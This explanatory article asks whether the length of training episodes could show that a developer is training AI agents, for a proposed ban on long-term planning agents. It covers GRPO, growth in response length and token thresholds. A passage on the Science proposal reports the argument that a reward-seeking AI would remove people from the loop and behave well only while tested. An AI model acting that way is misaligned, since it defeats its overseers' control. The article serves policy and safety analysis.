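# Long chain-of-thought reasoning and the use of episode length to detect AI agent training

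## Why episode length is considered as a sign of agent training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at working through hard problems in mathematics or code, while agentic training uses it to teach a model to act over many steps, for instance with a web browser or command line.

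Some researchers want governments to let developers build AI tools but forbid autonomous general agents, meaning systems that pursue goals across many domains for long periods without a person directing each step. To enforce such a ban, inspectors would need a measurable sign that a developer is training an agent. One candidate is the length of training episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the score. The idea is that agents learn from long episodes and tools from short ones. Reasoning training complicates this, because a model that only solves an equation can write dozens of pages before it answers.

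### A mathematics problem and a software repair

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, includes this problem: if $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model receives the problem as text and writes its response one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The model first writes its working, called the chain of thought, and then gives a final answer in a fixed format. In the printed sample, it squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then stops and restarts the derivation within the same response. The correct answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. A program can check this kind of answer without looking at the working, and the result is the reward.

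During training the model answers each problem 16 times, and the algorithm grades every response against the other 15. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right responses somewhat more likely and those of the wrong ones somewhat less likely. This example leaves out a second reward that DeepSeek gave for putting the working between the proper tags. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on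 the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

In software repair, the model has to find things out as it goes. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fix reported bugs in public Python projects. The model could run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. In a demonstration they wrote for it, someone reports a bug in a script meant to print the first ten prime numbers. The model copies the script into a new file and runs it, which prints 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. In its next message, the model points out that 4, 6, 8 and 9 are not prime and traces the bug to a loop that stops one number too early. It corrects the line, runs the script again, gets the right list and submits.

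That episode has six turns. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of model output, and each of these six ends in a tool call, a request for outside software to do something. Each of the first five is followed by an outside observation, which is text the model did not write, such as the printed list of numbers. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to individual turns, explains that training adjusts the model on the tokens it wrote and treats tool output as part of the environment. The equation episode had one turn and no tool call, so no outside text entered it after the prompt.

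The real training tasks were harder than the prime number example. Golubev and colleagues used 7,249 tasks, each with a bug report, a copy of the project and a set of tests. They allowed the model 40 turns per attempt at first and 80 later. An attempt scored 1 if the repaired code passed the tests and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for long attempts. The learning rule closely resembled DeepSeek's, but used ten attempts per problem instead of 16. The model's success rate on a standard test of software repair rose from 11% to 39%, though about nine points of that gain came from an earlier stage in which the model was trained to imitate its own successful attempts.

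The mathematics training and the repair training use the same family of algorithms and a pass-or-fail reward, so an inspector who saw only those would have a hard time telling which kind was going on. The two differ in what happens between the prompt and the reward.

The length of an episode depends on what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which parts of an episode deserve the reward, treats each token as an action in reasoning training and the whole response at each turn as an action in agentic training. Under the token convention, a 23,000-token solution to a competition problem is an episode of 23,000 steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) instead describes conventional fine-tuning on single responses as a decision problem with one step, because the episode ends when the response does. Both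 descriptions are mathematically sound, so an inspector has to choose a unit before setting a threshold. Tokens are the obvious choice because developers already set a response cap, the maximum number of tokens in one response.

### What a ban on agents would have to measure

The best-known proposal to forbid a class of agents appears in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article calls on governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

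Cohen and colleagues argue that if an advanced system has the objective of maximising its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has an incentive to take those people out of the loop. They say the same incentive arises for long-term planners in general, whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning. They also expect safety tests to miss the danger in the most capable systems. Michael Cohen said in an interview recorded by the Center for AI Policy in September 2024 that a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If he is right, a rule has to apply to the training, because inspecting the finished system comes too late.

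The proposal gives little detail on what to measure. It would treat systems as dangerously capable if developers trained them with enough resources that they might have the dangerous capabilities. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that the proposal gives no figure for these resources and that its only specific criterion is training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen called it a crude proxy and did not commit to a threshold, suggesting only a power of ten with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. Cohen also accepted that the rule would stop some harmless systems and would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they become.

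That last exemption is hard to apply with a rule that counts operations, because it depends on the kind of training a system had and compute measures only the amount. The same $10^{25}$ operations could go into a model that writes proofs or into one that runs a business unattended. Cohen spoke of estimating the "training regime" that a dangerous agent would need, as well as the resources. This leaves room for a criterion about the kind of training, but Cohen did not propose one.

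In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI development that governments should prohibit from development that they should manage, and asks that definitions of the prohibited kind be as crisp as possible and practical to verify. Compute suits that purpose because inspectors can quantify and audit it with little ambiguity, a large advantage that any alternative measure has to match. Episode length appeals for much the same reason, since it is a number, leaves traces in the training code and logs, and has at least some bearing on what kind of training took place.

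### The argument for a length threshold

A length threshold is a limit, set by a rule, above which an episode counts as evidence of agentic training. The case for having one rests on three premises:

1. Training over long episodes is what produces long-range planning.
2. Agentic training needs long episodes.
3. Training that the rules permit rarely has long episodes.

Long episodes are linked to long-range planning because an algorithm that counts reward only up to the end of an episode never reinforces a plan whose benefits come later. Cohen had earlier based a safety design on this fact, and described the design in the Center for AI Policy interview. In it, an agent talks with one person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Any effect the agent has on the outside world comes too late to change its reward, so it has no reason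 to cause one, even if it understands how.

Short episodes remove a reason for a model to plan past their end. The converse argument, that longer episodes let training reward longer plans, is weaker because long episodes don't necessarily teach planning. A model can work through a very long algebraic derivation and be rewarded for one correct answer without planning any actions in the world. Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith have also contributed to a dispute over whether the goals a model acquires can extend past the end of its training episodes.

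The premise that agentic training needs long episodes describes current practice well. Zhang gives a range of ten to more than 100 turns per episode, with totals that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Agents in one software-repair set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, has a coding stage with episodes of tens to hundreds of tool calls.

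Figures from Golubev and colleagues, however, give some reason to doubt that agent training needs long episodes, even if it often has them. In their second stage, they doubled the maximum number of turns and amount of text per episode, and also moved to harder problems. The success rate rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on the main test but changed little on two sets of newer tasks (36.5% to 35.0% and 31.2% to 31.7%). Most of the agent's gain from reinforcement learning had come earlier, with the shorter limits.

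They were also pushing episodes to be shorter all along. The deduction for long attempts starts at ten turns and grows in a straight line up to the maximum:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{10 - n}{T_{\max} - 10} \quad \text{for } n \ge 10,$$

where $n$ is the number of turns and $T_{\max}$ the most allowed. With a maximum of 40, a successful repair in 25 turns earns $1 - 15/30 = 0.5$, and one that takes all 40 earns nothing. Developers, in other words, already have a dial for episode length and already turn it down for reasons of their own. A length threshold would give them another reason.

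The remaining premise is that permitted training rarely has long episodes. A few years ago, this would have been a safe assumption. Reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023 mostly taught chatbots to give answers that people liked, and Zhang puts a typical response at around 500 tokens. Almost any threshold between that and agentic episodes of 100,000 tokens or more would have separated the two. Reasoning training has since produced much longer responses. Zhang reports 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens for a single response to a hard competition problem, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a response cap of 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek later raised to 65,536. By comparison, the first stage of the software-repair training allowed about 65,000 tokens for an entire episode, including tool output. The prime-number demonstration has six turns and five outside observations but takes up only about three pages.

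Long reasoning confounds the use of episode length as a sign of agentic training, because a model working through algebra can produce a long episode without tools or outside observations. A length threshold can therefore flag a reasoning episode as agentic, or miss an agentic episode that stays under the limit. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes long-horizon work from long context. The worry about agents concerns long-horizon work, but a token count measures only the amount of text.

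The sections that follow test each of the three premises, beginning with the claim that permitted training rarely has long episodes.

### No agreement or law built on episode length

Existing proposals rely on compute. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify thresholds, and every numerical threshold applies to total operations in training, operations in post-training (the later stage, which includes reinforcement learning), or the speed or quantity of the hardware. The strict ceilings on total training compute range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. One proposal also requires a licence when a developer modifies a system in a way that increases its capabilities, without giving a number. The other four concentrate on methods of verification and leave the threshold open. None of the listed thresholds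 concerns the length of a training episode. However, the comparison excludes proposals that introduce only a single policy, so it would not include a stand-alone suggestion for a length limit.

Some of the tools a length check would need have already been proposed. Four of the eight proposals include cryptographic proof of what a training run involved, and three would have inspectors rerun declared workloads. Article IV of a draft treaty, published on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the parties would have to hand over all the training code in advance and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The article sets no limit on response length or number of turns, but inspectors could find a run's caps on both in the code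 within a few minutes.

Inspectors could use episode length inside monitored facilities to distinguish between kinds of training runs that look permitted. A length check would not replace the compute rules, because it can't help inspectors find hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding these will be the hardest problem for any agreement, one that gets harder as the computing needed for dangerous capabilities shrinks.

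The episode-length threshold is an idea under examination, and the main legal example, the EU AI Act, offers no precedent for it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Osogami would add a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, but that cap would apply to agents in use, not to the length of training episodes.

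## How reasoning training produces very long single responses

Developers who run reasoning training set a maximum response length but usually no minimum or target. Response length depends on what the training rewards. In several published runs, responses grew to tens of thousands of tokens, mostly alongside better answers to hard problems. But part of the growth can come from the arithmetic of the learning rule, and in some runs the answers improved while the responses stayed short.

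### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, describes a single step in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The step starts with the model writing 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program then scores the final answers. For programming problems, it runs the submitted code against test cases.

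The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gives each response an advantage relative to its group of 16 and adjusts the model accordingly, as in the equation example. Clipping keeps the adjustment small by removing any benefit from changing probabilities beyond a set factor. A small penalty also limits how far the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

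DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million responses. Nobody graded the reasoning in any of them, and the scoring program had no penalty for length.

### Why checking and backtracking become more common

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so whatever a successful response contains becomes more likely, including habits such as checking a result. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time when it stops at its first result and 50% of the time when it checks that result. In a group of 16 responses, eight stop and get two right, while eight check and get four right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The average advantage is then +0.26 for the responses that check and −0.26 for those that don't.

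The update therefore makes checking more likely, even though no one rewarded it directly. Checking uses tokens, so responses get longer. The same applies to dropping a failed approach and starting again, or solving the problem a second way to see whether the answers agree.

This works only if the model already does some checking before training starts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. The base model already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha", and sometimes went back to verify the conditions of the problem. Reinforcement learning then made this behavior more common.

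DeepSeek tracked the change by counting ten words that three people had picked as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These are raw counts, and the list includes "but" and "however", so longer responses alone would have raised them. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. But a model may check most on the problems it finds hardest, so this is weaker evidence against checking than it seems.

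An experiment with programming problems gives more direct support. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a team led from ByteDance's Seed research group trained a model with 36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to judge whether a given solution was correct. It practised on about 160,000 candidate solutions, and its reward depended only on the verdict. By the end, it wrote about 10,000 tokens per verdict and was right about 89% of the time. The team then trained this model to write its own solutions. At any given response length, it solved more problems than a model that hadn't first been trained to judge solutions. The team suspects that it had become better at judging its own work. The earlier training was also extra practice on programming, which might explain some of the gain.

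*RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that responses grow longer mainly as a side effect of GRPO's even spread of credit, combined with scaling by length, and not because of reflection. GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, whether or not it helped. Under that assumption, the paper shows, the method reduces to fine-tuning a model on its own responses, with positive weights for right ones and negative weights for wrong ones. A simple procedure of this kind did about as well as GRPO on grade-school mathematics and number puzzles.

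Giving equal credit to every part of a successful response explains why useless passages survive, but not why they would multiply. A passage that has no effect on the chance of a right answer turns up in right and wrong responses alike, so its average advantage is about zero. Even credit would produce a steady push towards length only in combination with the scaling, which depends on the exact learning rule.

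### From 32,768 tokens to 120,000

DeepSeek doubled the response cap for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at about step 8,200 of training, which continued for about 2,200 more steps. Guo and colleagues report a "substantial jump" in both response length and performance when the cap changed. A response that reaches the cap is cut off before its final answer and can't earn the reward for a correct one, so the jump suggests that the old cap had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded. The higher cap also makes the late spike in the use of "wait" harder to interpret, because the two came at around the same time.

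Accuracy improved most on hard problems over the whole training run. On the MATH dataset, which sorts competition problems into five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also observed that the finished DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, although it still sometimes overthinks easy questions.

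ByteDance's model went well past these lengths. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 problems from programming competitions and tested it on 456 others, from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A solution earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 if it failed any. Most runs had a cap of 90,000 tokens, and any response that exceeded it counted as wrong. As the training went on, responses grew longer and accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the average length:

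$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log(\text{average tokens}).$$

On such a line, each doubling of length comes with the same gain in accuracy. Going from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens adds as much accuracy as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes four times as many extra tokens.

The team calls the line an empirical regularity of its own set-up and does not claim that it holds universally. Each point on the line is a later stage of the same training, so the effect of length is mixed with that of anything else the model learned in the meantime. Without the warm-up in judging solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 0.33 once responses averaged around 70,000 tokens. With the warm-up, it reached about 0.38 at a similar length. When the researchers raised the cap for the warmed-up model to 120,000 tokens, accuracy kept rising along the same line, just as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had improved further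 when allowed longer responses.

They also tried a softer limit. Under a hard cap, a correct solution of 89,999 tokens earns full reward and one of 90,001 earns nothing. They replaced this with a cap drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so that the expected reward for a correct solution $y$ falls gradually with its length:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & |y| \le 60{,}000 \\ \dfrac{90{,}000-|y|}{30{,}000} & 60{,}000 < |y| < 90{,}000 \\ 0 & |y| \ge 90{,}000. \end{cases}$$

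A correct solution of 75,000 tokens earns 0.5 on average. Wrong solutions earn nothing at any length, so the model loses nothing by working longer on a problem it would otherwise fail. The researchers chose 60,000 tokens because most correct solutions already fit within that length. The change made the line steeper, so the model was more accurate with the same number of tokens.

The computation required kept Zhang and colleagues from going further. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the computation in that part of the model. With responses averaging about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 1,024 chip-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training took about 101,000 chip-hours on the newer H800, or roughly ten per step, by the figures in the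 supplement. Steps in both studies usually had 512 responses. Much longer responses are an obvious part of the hundredfold gap, though differences in chips, models and software also account for some of it. Zhang and colleagues responded by spreading further reasoning over many shorter responses.

A developer can also move the length down and up on purpose. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters at Nvidia. For the 8-billion models, they divided the mathematics training into three stages with different caps:

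- **24,000 tokens.** The models arrived with a tendency to ramble, and at first 30–50% of responses ran out of room. The developers skipped these responses instead of scoring them as failures, because they feared that punishing them would hurt performance on difficult problems. After around 100 steps, only about 15% of responses were still unfinished, and the average settled near 16,000 tokens.
- **32,000 tokens.** Unfinished responses now scored zero. Accuracy on the easy and medium problems of the AIME came close to its ceiling, at 99% and 85%. On the hard ones it stayed below 30%.
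- **40,000 tokens.** Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 30% to 40%, and the rest held steady.

The 14-billion-parameter model started at 28,000 tokens and went straight to 40,000. The gain from the last stage fits the pattern in the other two projects, but it is based on few problems. The test includes 60 problems from two years of the AIME, and only some of those count as hard.

Earlier in the same pipeline, the Nvidia team had trained the models to follow instructions precisely, with responses capped at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, which shortened their reasoning. The shorter reasoning lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 75.1% to 72.3%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.3%. After the mathematics stages, the scores were 80.2% for the smaller model and 83.3% for the larger one.

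### How the learning rule can lengthen responses

The usual form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the quantity it maximises is

$$J = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_G}{G}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $m_i$ the contribution of response $i$, $L_i$ its length in tokens, and $A_i$ its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping limits. The factor $1/L_i$ is the most important part.

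In the earlier example of 16 responses with four right answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.00058 in the short answer and −0.000058 in the long one. The penalty per token shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer, and here it is ten times smaller for the long answer. Without the division, all the tokens in both answers would have the same weight.

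The effect is reversed for correct answers. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a correct one of 10,000, so the rule favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a correction, which they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

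They compared the two rules on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using problems from MATH. Under both rules, responses lengthened as the reward rose, but only under ordinary GRPO did they keep lengthening after the reward began to level off. The corrected rule also made wrong answers to the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. So the bias caused some of the growth, mostly in wrong answers, but the growth that accompanied better results remained under the unbiased rule. The model was far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, and the experiment can't show how much of the growth the bias would cause at that size.

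DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training may not have had this bias. The formula that Guo and colleagues print in *Nature* uses one probability ratio for the whole response and doesn't divide by length, but the code may have differed from the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five public code repositories for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula also doesn't divide by length, and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers kept the division from earlier stages of training, where it does no harm because every text has the same length.

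Other features of a learning rule can limit response length. PPO often subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model. A longer response incurs more of these penalties, and DeepSeek's supplement suggests that this may keep responses from growing. GRPO applies its drift penalty outside the reward.

A newer objective, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), can even make responses shorter. Developers like it because it is more stable for some large models. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a study from the Chinese company Meituan, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-and-image model with GRPO and with GSPO and kept everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. GSPO uses one ratio per response, and its clipping discards whole responses instead of single tokens. With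 common settings it discards more wrong responses than right ones, so right answers dominate the update, and among those GSPO favours short ones.

The Meituan researchers corrected this by multiplying each response's term by its length. Responses became longer, and accuracy improved too:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, corrected | AIME 2025, GSPO | AIME 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
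| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

Removing a length bias shortened responses in one study and lengthened them in the other, because one uncorrected rule favored long responses and the other favored short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias in ordinary GRPO matters little, since the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel within a training step. That's hard to reconcile with the runaway failures in the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, unless wrong answers there were longer than right ones from the start. In that case, the discount for length would mainly reduce the penalties for wrong answers.

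### When responses do not grow

Response length also depends on the training problems, because longer responses help little on problems that take only a few lines of working. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained with GSPO on a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, responses became much shorter. The same algorithm made responses longer after they added a set of harder mathematics problems.

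So does the reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study from Meta, compared the usual right-or-wrong reward with one based on how probable the model finds a known reference answer after its own working. If $p$ is the problem, $z$ the chain of thought and $a^*$ the reference answer, that reward is

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z),$$

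where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probability the model assigns. With this reward, the chain of thought got shorter at the start of training in every setting. On problems with short, checkable answers it later recovered. On tasks with long answers, including mathematical proofs, it stayed very short, and the model ended up performing about as well as one trained to give the answer with no working at all. The right-or-wrong reward caused no such shortening on the checkable problems. Mathematics training can therefore produce long or short reasoning depending on whether the developer asks for a number or a proof, and on how the score comes about.

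*Where and What to Reward* reports a rise in accuracy with little change in response length. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight ways, varying the problems and the source of the reward. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. The median response was 466 tokens long before training and between 433 and 557 afterwards. In an error analysis of four of the runs, most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning mistakes and only a small part from better formatting.

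The study's learning rule weighted every token in a batch equally, so it didn't have GRPO's discount for long failures. It was a version of PPO without the penalty for drift, so that penalty can't have kept the responses short. The cap of 3,072 tokens was far above the typical response length and probably had little effect on these problems either. But the runs were small, at 60 rounds of training on 5,000 prompts, and the model ran in a mode without extended thinking. It also stayed weak on hard problems. Its average over three years of the AIME rose from 7.7% to at most 14.3%, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the 2024 problems. The study shows that a model can learn to reason better within about 500 tokens, but it gives little reason to expect that a model could learn to solve olympiad problems that way.

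### What response length measures

An inspector who wants to know how long the responses in a training run are can look up the cap in the code or work out a typical length from the logs. The two can be far apart:

| Training run | Response cap | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 4-billion model | 3,072 | 433–557 (median, MATH500) |
| Wang and colleagues, first mathematics stage | about 24,000 | about 16,000 (training problems) |
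| Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 32,768 | about 6,100 (correct mathematics solutions) |
| Zhang and colleagues, before the extension | 90,000 | about 70,000 (late in training) |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from nearly 400,000 correct, readable mathematics solutions that DeepSeek collected partway through training, so it excludes long failed attempts. Even so, a typical response used from about a sixth to more than three quarters of the cap. The cap is the maximum length the developer allows, and a developer may set it at 32,768 tokens to accommodate a few hard problems.

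Within a single run, average response length is a fair guide to how much working the model has learned to write out, and it often rises with accuracy. Comparisons between runs are much less informative. ByteDance's two models wrote responses of about the same length but differed by five percentage points in accuracy, and at Meituan, changing one factor in the formula increased the number of tokens by half. Someone who knew only that average length had doubled between two runs couldn't tell whether the problems had become harder, the developer had raised the length cap, or the model's failed responses had become longer.

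The length of a response also doesn't indicate whether the model interacted with anything outside itself. The mathematics prompts in DeepSeek's training averaged 122 tokens, and the model wrote everything after the prompt. ByteDance's programs ran only after a response was complete, so the test results affected the reward but never entered the text the model was working from. DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug fixes from real projects on GitHub, similar to the repairs that software agents learn to make. But DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use tools, so it had to work from the bug report and faulty code in the prompt, and each episode had one turn regardless of how many tokens it wrote.

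## Whether a token limit can tell reasoning episodes from agentic ones

Single reasoning responses can now reach 100,000 tokens, so the low thresholds that would have worked in 2023 would mistake some reasoning episodes for agentic ones. Raising the threshold would miss some agents, because some developers train them on episodes of only a few thousand tokens. No threshold sorts all the published training recipes correctly. A very high one avoids false alarms for now but misses most of the agentic recipes.

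### The condition for perfect separation

Write $\ell(e)$ for the length of episode $e$, and suppose a rule flags every episode longer than $T$ tokens. The rule makes no mistakes only if

$$\max_{e\ \text{reasoning}} \ell(e) \;\le\; T \;<\; \min_{e\ \text{agentic}} \ell(e).$$

A token limit $T$ can separate permitted episodes from forbidden ones only if the longest permitted episode is shorter than the shortest forbidden one. This condition may not hold even if agentic episodes are ten times longer on average.

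When the condition fails, two error rates describe how badly a threshold does:

$$\alpha(T) = P(\ell > T \mid \text{reasoning}), \qquad \beta(T) = P(\ell \le T \mid \text{agentic}).$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of reasoning episodes that the rule flags, and the miss rate is the share of agentic episodes that it fails to flag.

If agentic training is rare, most of a token limit's flags can be wrong even when its error rates seem tolerable. If 100 of 1,000 episodes are agentic, a rule with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate flags 80 agentic episodes and 90 reasoning ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

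### How long agentic episodes are

Zhang's survey gives typical lengths for several kinds of training task:

| Task | Turns | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household text games and web shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
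| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang cites no source for the individual rows, so the ranges are rough. Even so, the range for competition mathematics, which uses no tools, overlaps almost completely with those for text games and web shopping. The software set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens is near the bottom of the range for software repair.

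Software agents now take many more turns than they did two years ago. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for software repair, the median successful run with GPT-4 took 12 turns, and three quarters finished within 18. *TurnCost* (2026) sampled 600 runs from a public collection of about 207,000, covering two newer models, each run on two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The four combinations typically took 60, 71, 97 and 134 turns. One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test in which a user keeps sending corrections, lasted more than 1,000 agent steps.

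Those runs come from finished agents, and the tasks differ between the studies. Developers usually allow shorter runs in training. Golubev and colleagues set a limit of 40 turns, and later 80. Agents in use also have limits, and *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) lists caps of 40 iterations for one repair agent and 100 for another.

Some agentic episodes are short. In *SIGHT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, receives the three most relevant passages, notes the useful evidence, and either searches again or answers. They capped the response at 4,096 tokens and the number of searches at six. On test questions, the trained models averaged fewer than two searches. This is agentic training by any ordinary definition, since the model chooses its queries and acts on the results, but an episode can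 be shorter than an attempt at a hard algebra problem.

Software agents can train on short episodes too. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on real programming tasks under three limits:

- With 10 tool calls and 3,000 tokens, training brought no improvement, and the success rate stayed at 3%.
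- With 25 calls and 4,000 tokens, it rose from 4% to 18%.
- With 40 calls and 6,000 tokens, it rose from 4% to 22%.

A higher token limit helped considerably, which is consistent with the case for a length threshold. But all of the improvement happened below 6,000 tokens, a fifth of what a model may write on one competition problem. The paper calls the limit a context window in one place and a response length in another, so the limit may not include tool output.

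In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, where an agent types commands to do household chores such as finding an apple, heating it and putting it on a side table. They allowed 50 turns of up to 512 tokens each, so the model could write at most 25,600 tokens in an episode. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they allowed 15 turns, or at most 7,680 tokens.

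The longest reasoning cap described so far, ByteDance's 120,000 tokens, is about 29 times the 4,096 tokens allowed for the search agent. No token limit can therefore perfectly separate reasoning episodes from agentic ones, and search episodes that end after one query widen the overlap further.

### Three ways to count the same episode

Unlike a single response, an agentic episode has no obvious length, because the model reads and writes many times. An inspector could measure it in at least three ways, and the ALFWorld training shows how much the results can differ. At each turn, the model receives a fresh prompt of at most 2,048 tokens with the task, some recent history and the available commands, and it replies with at most 512 tokens.

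- The longest text the model ever has in front of it is 2,048 + 512 = 2,560 tokens.
- The model writes up to 50 × 512 = 25,600 tokens in the whole episode.
- Adding up everything it reads and writes at every turn gives up to 50 × 2,560 = 128,000 tokens.

The counts differ by a factor of 50. A threshold of 8,000 tokens would flag the episode under the second and third counts but not the first.

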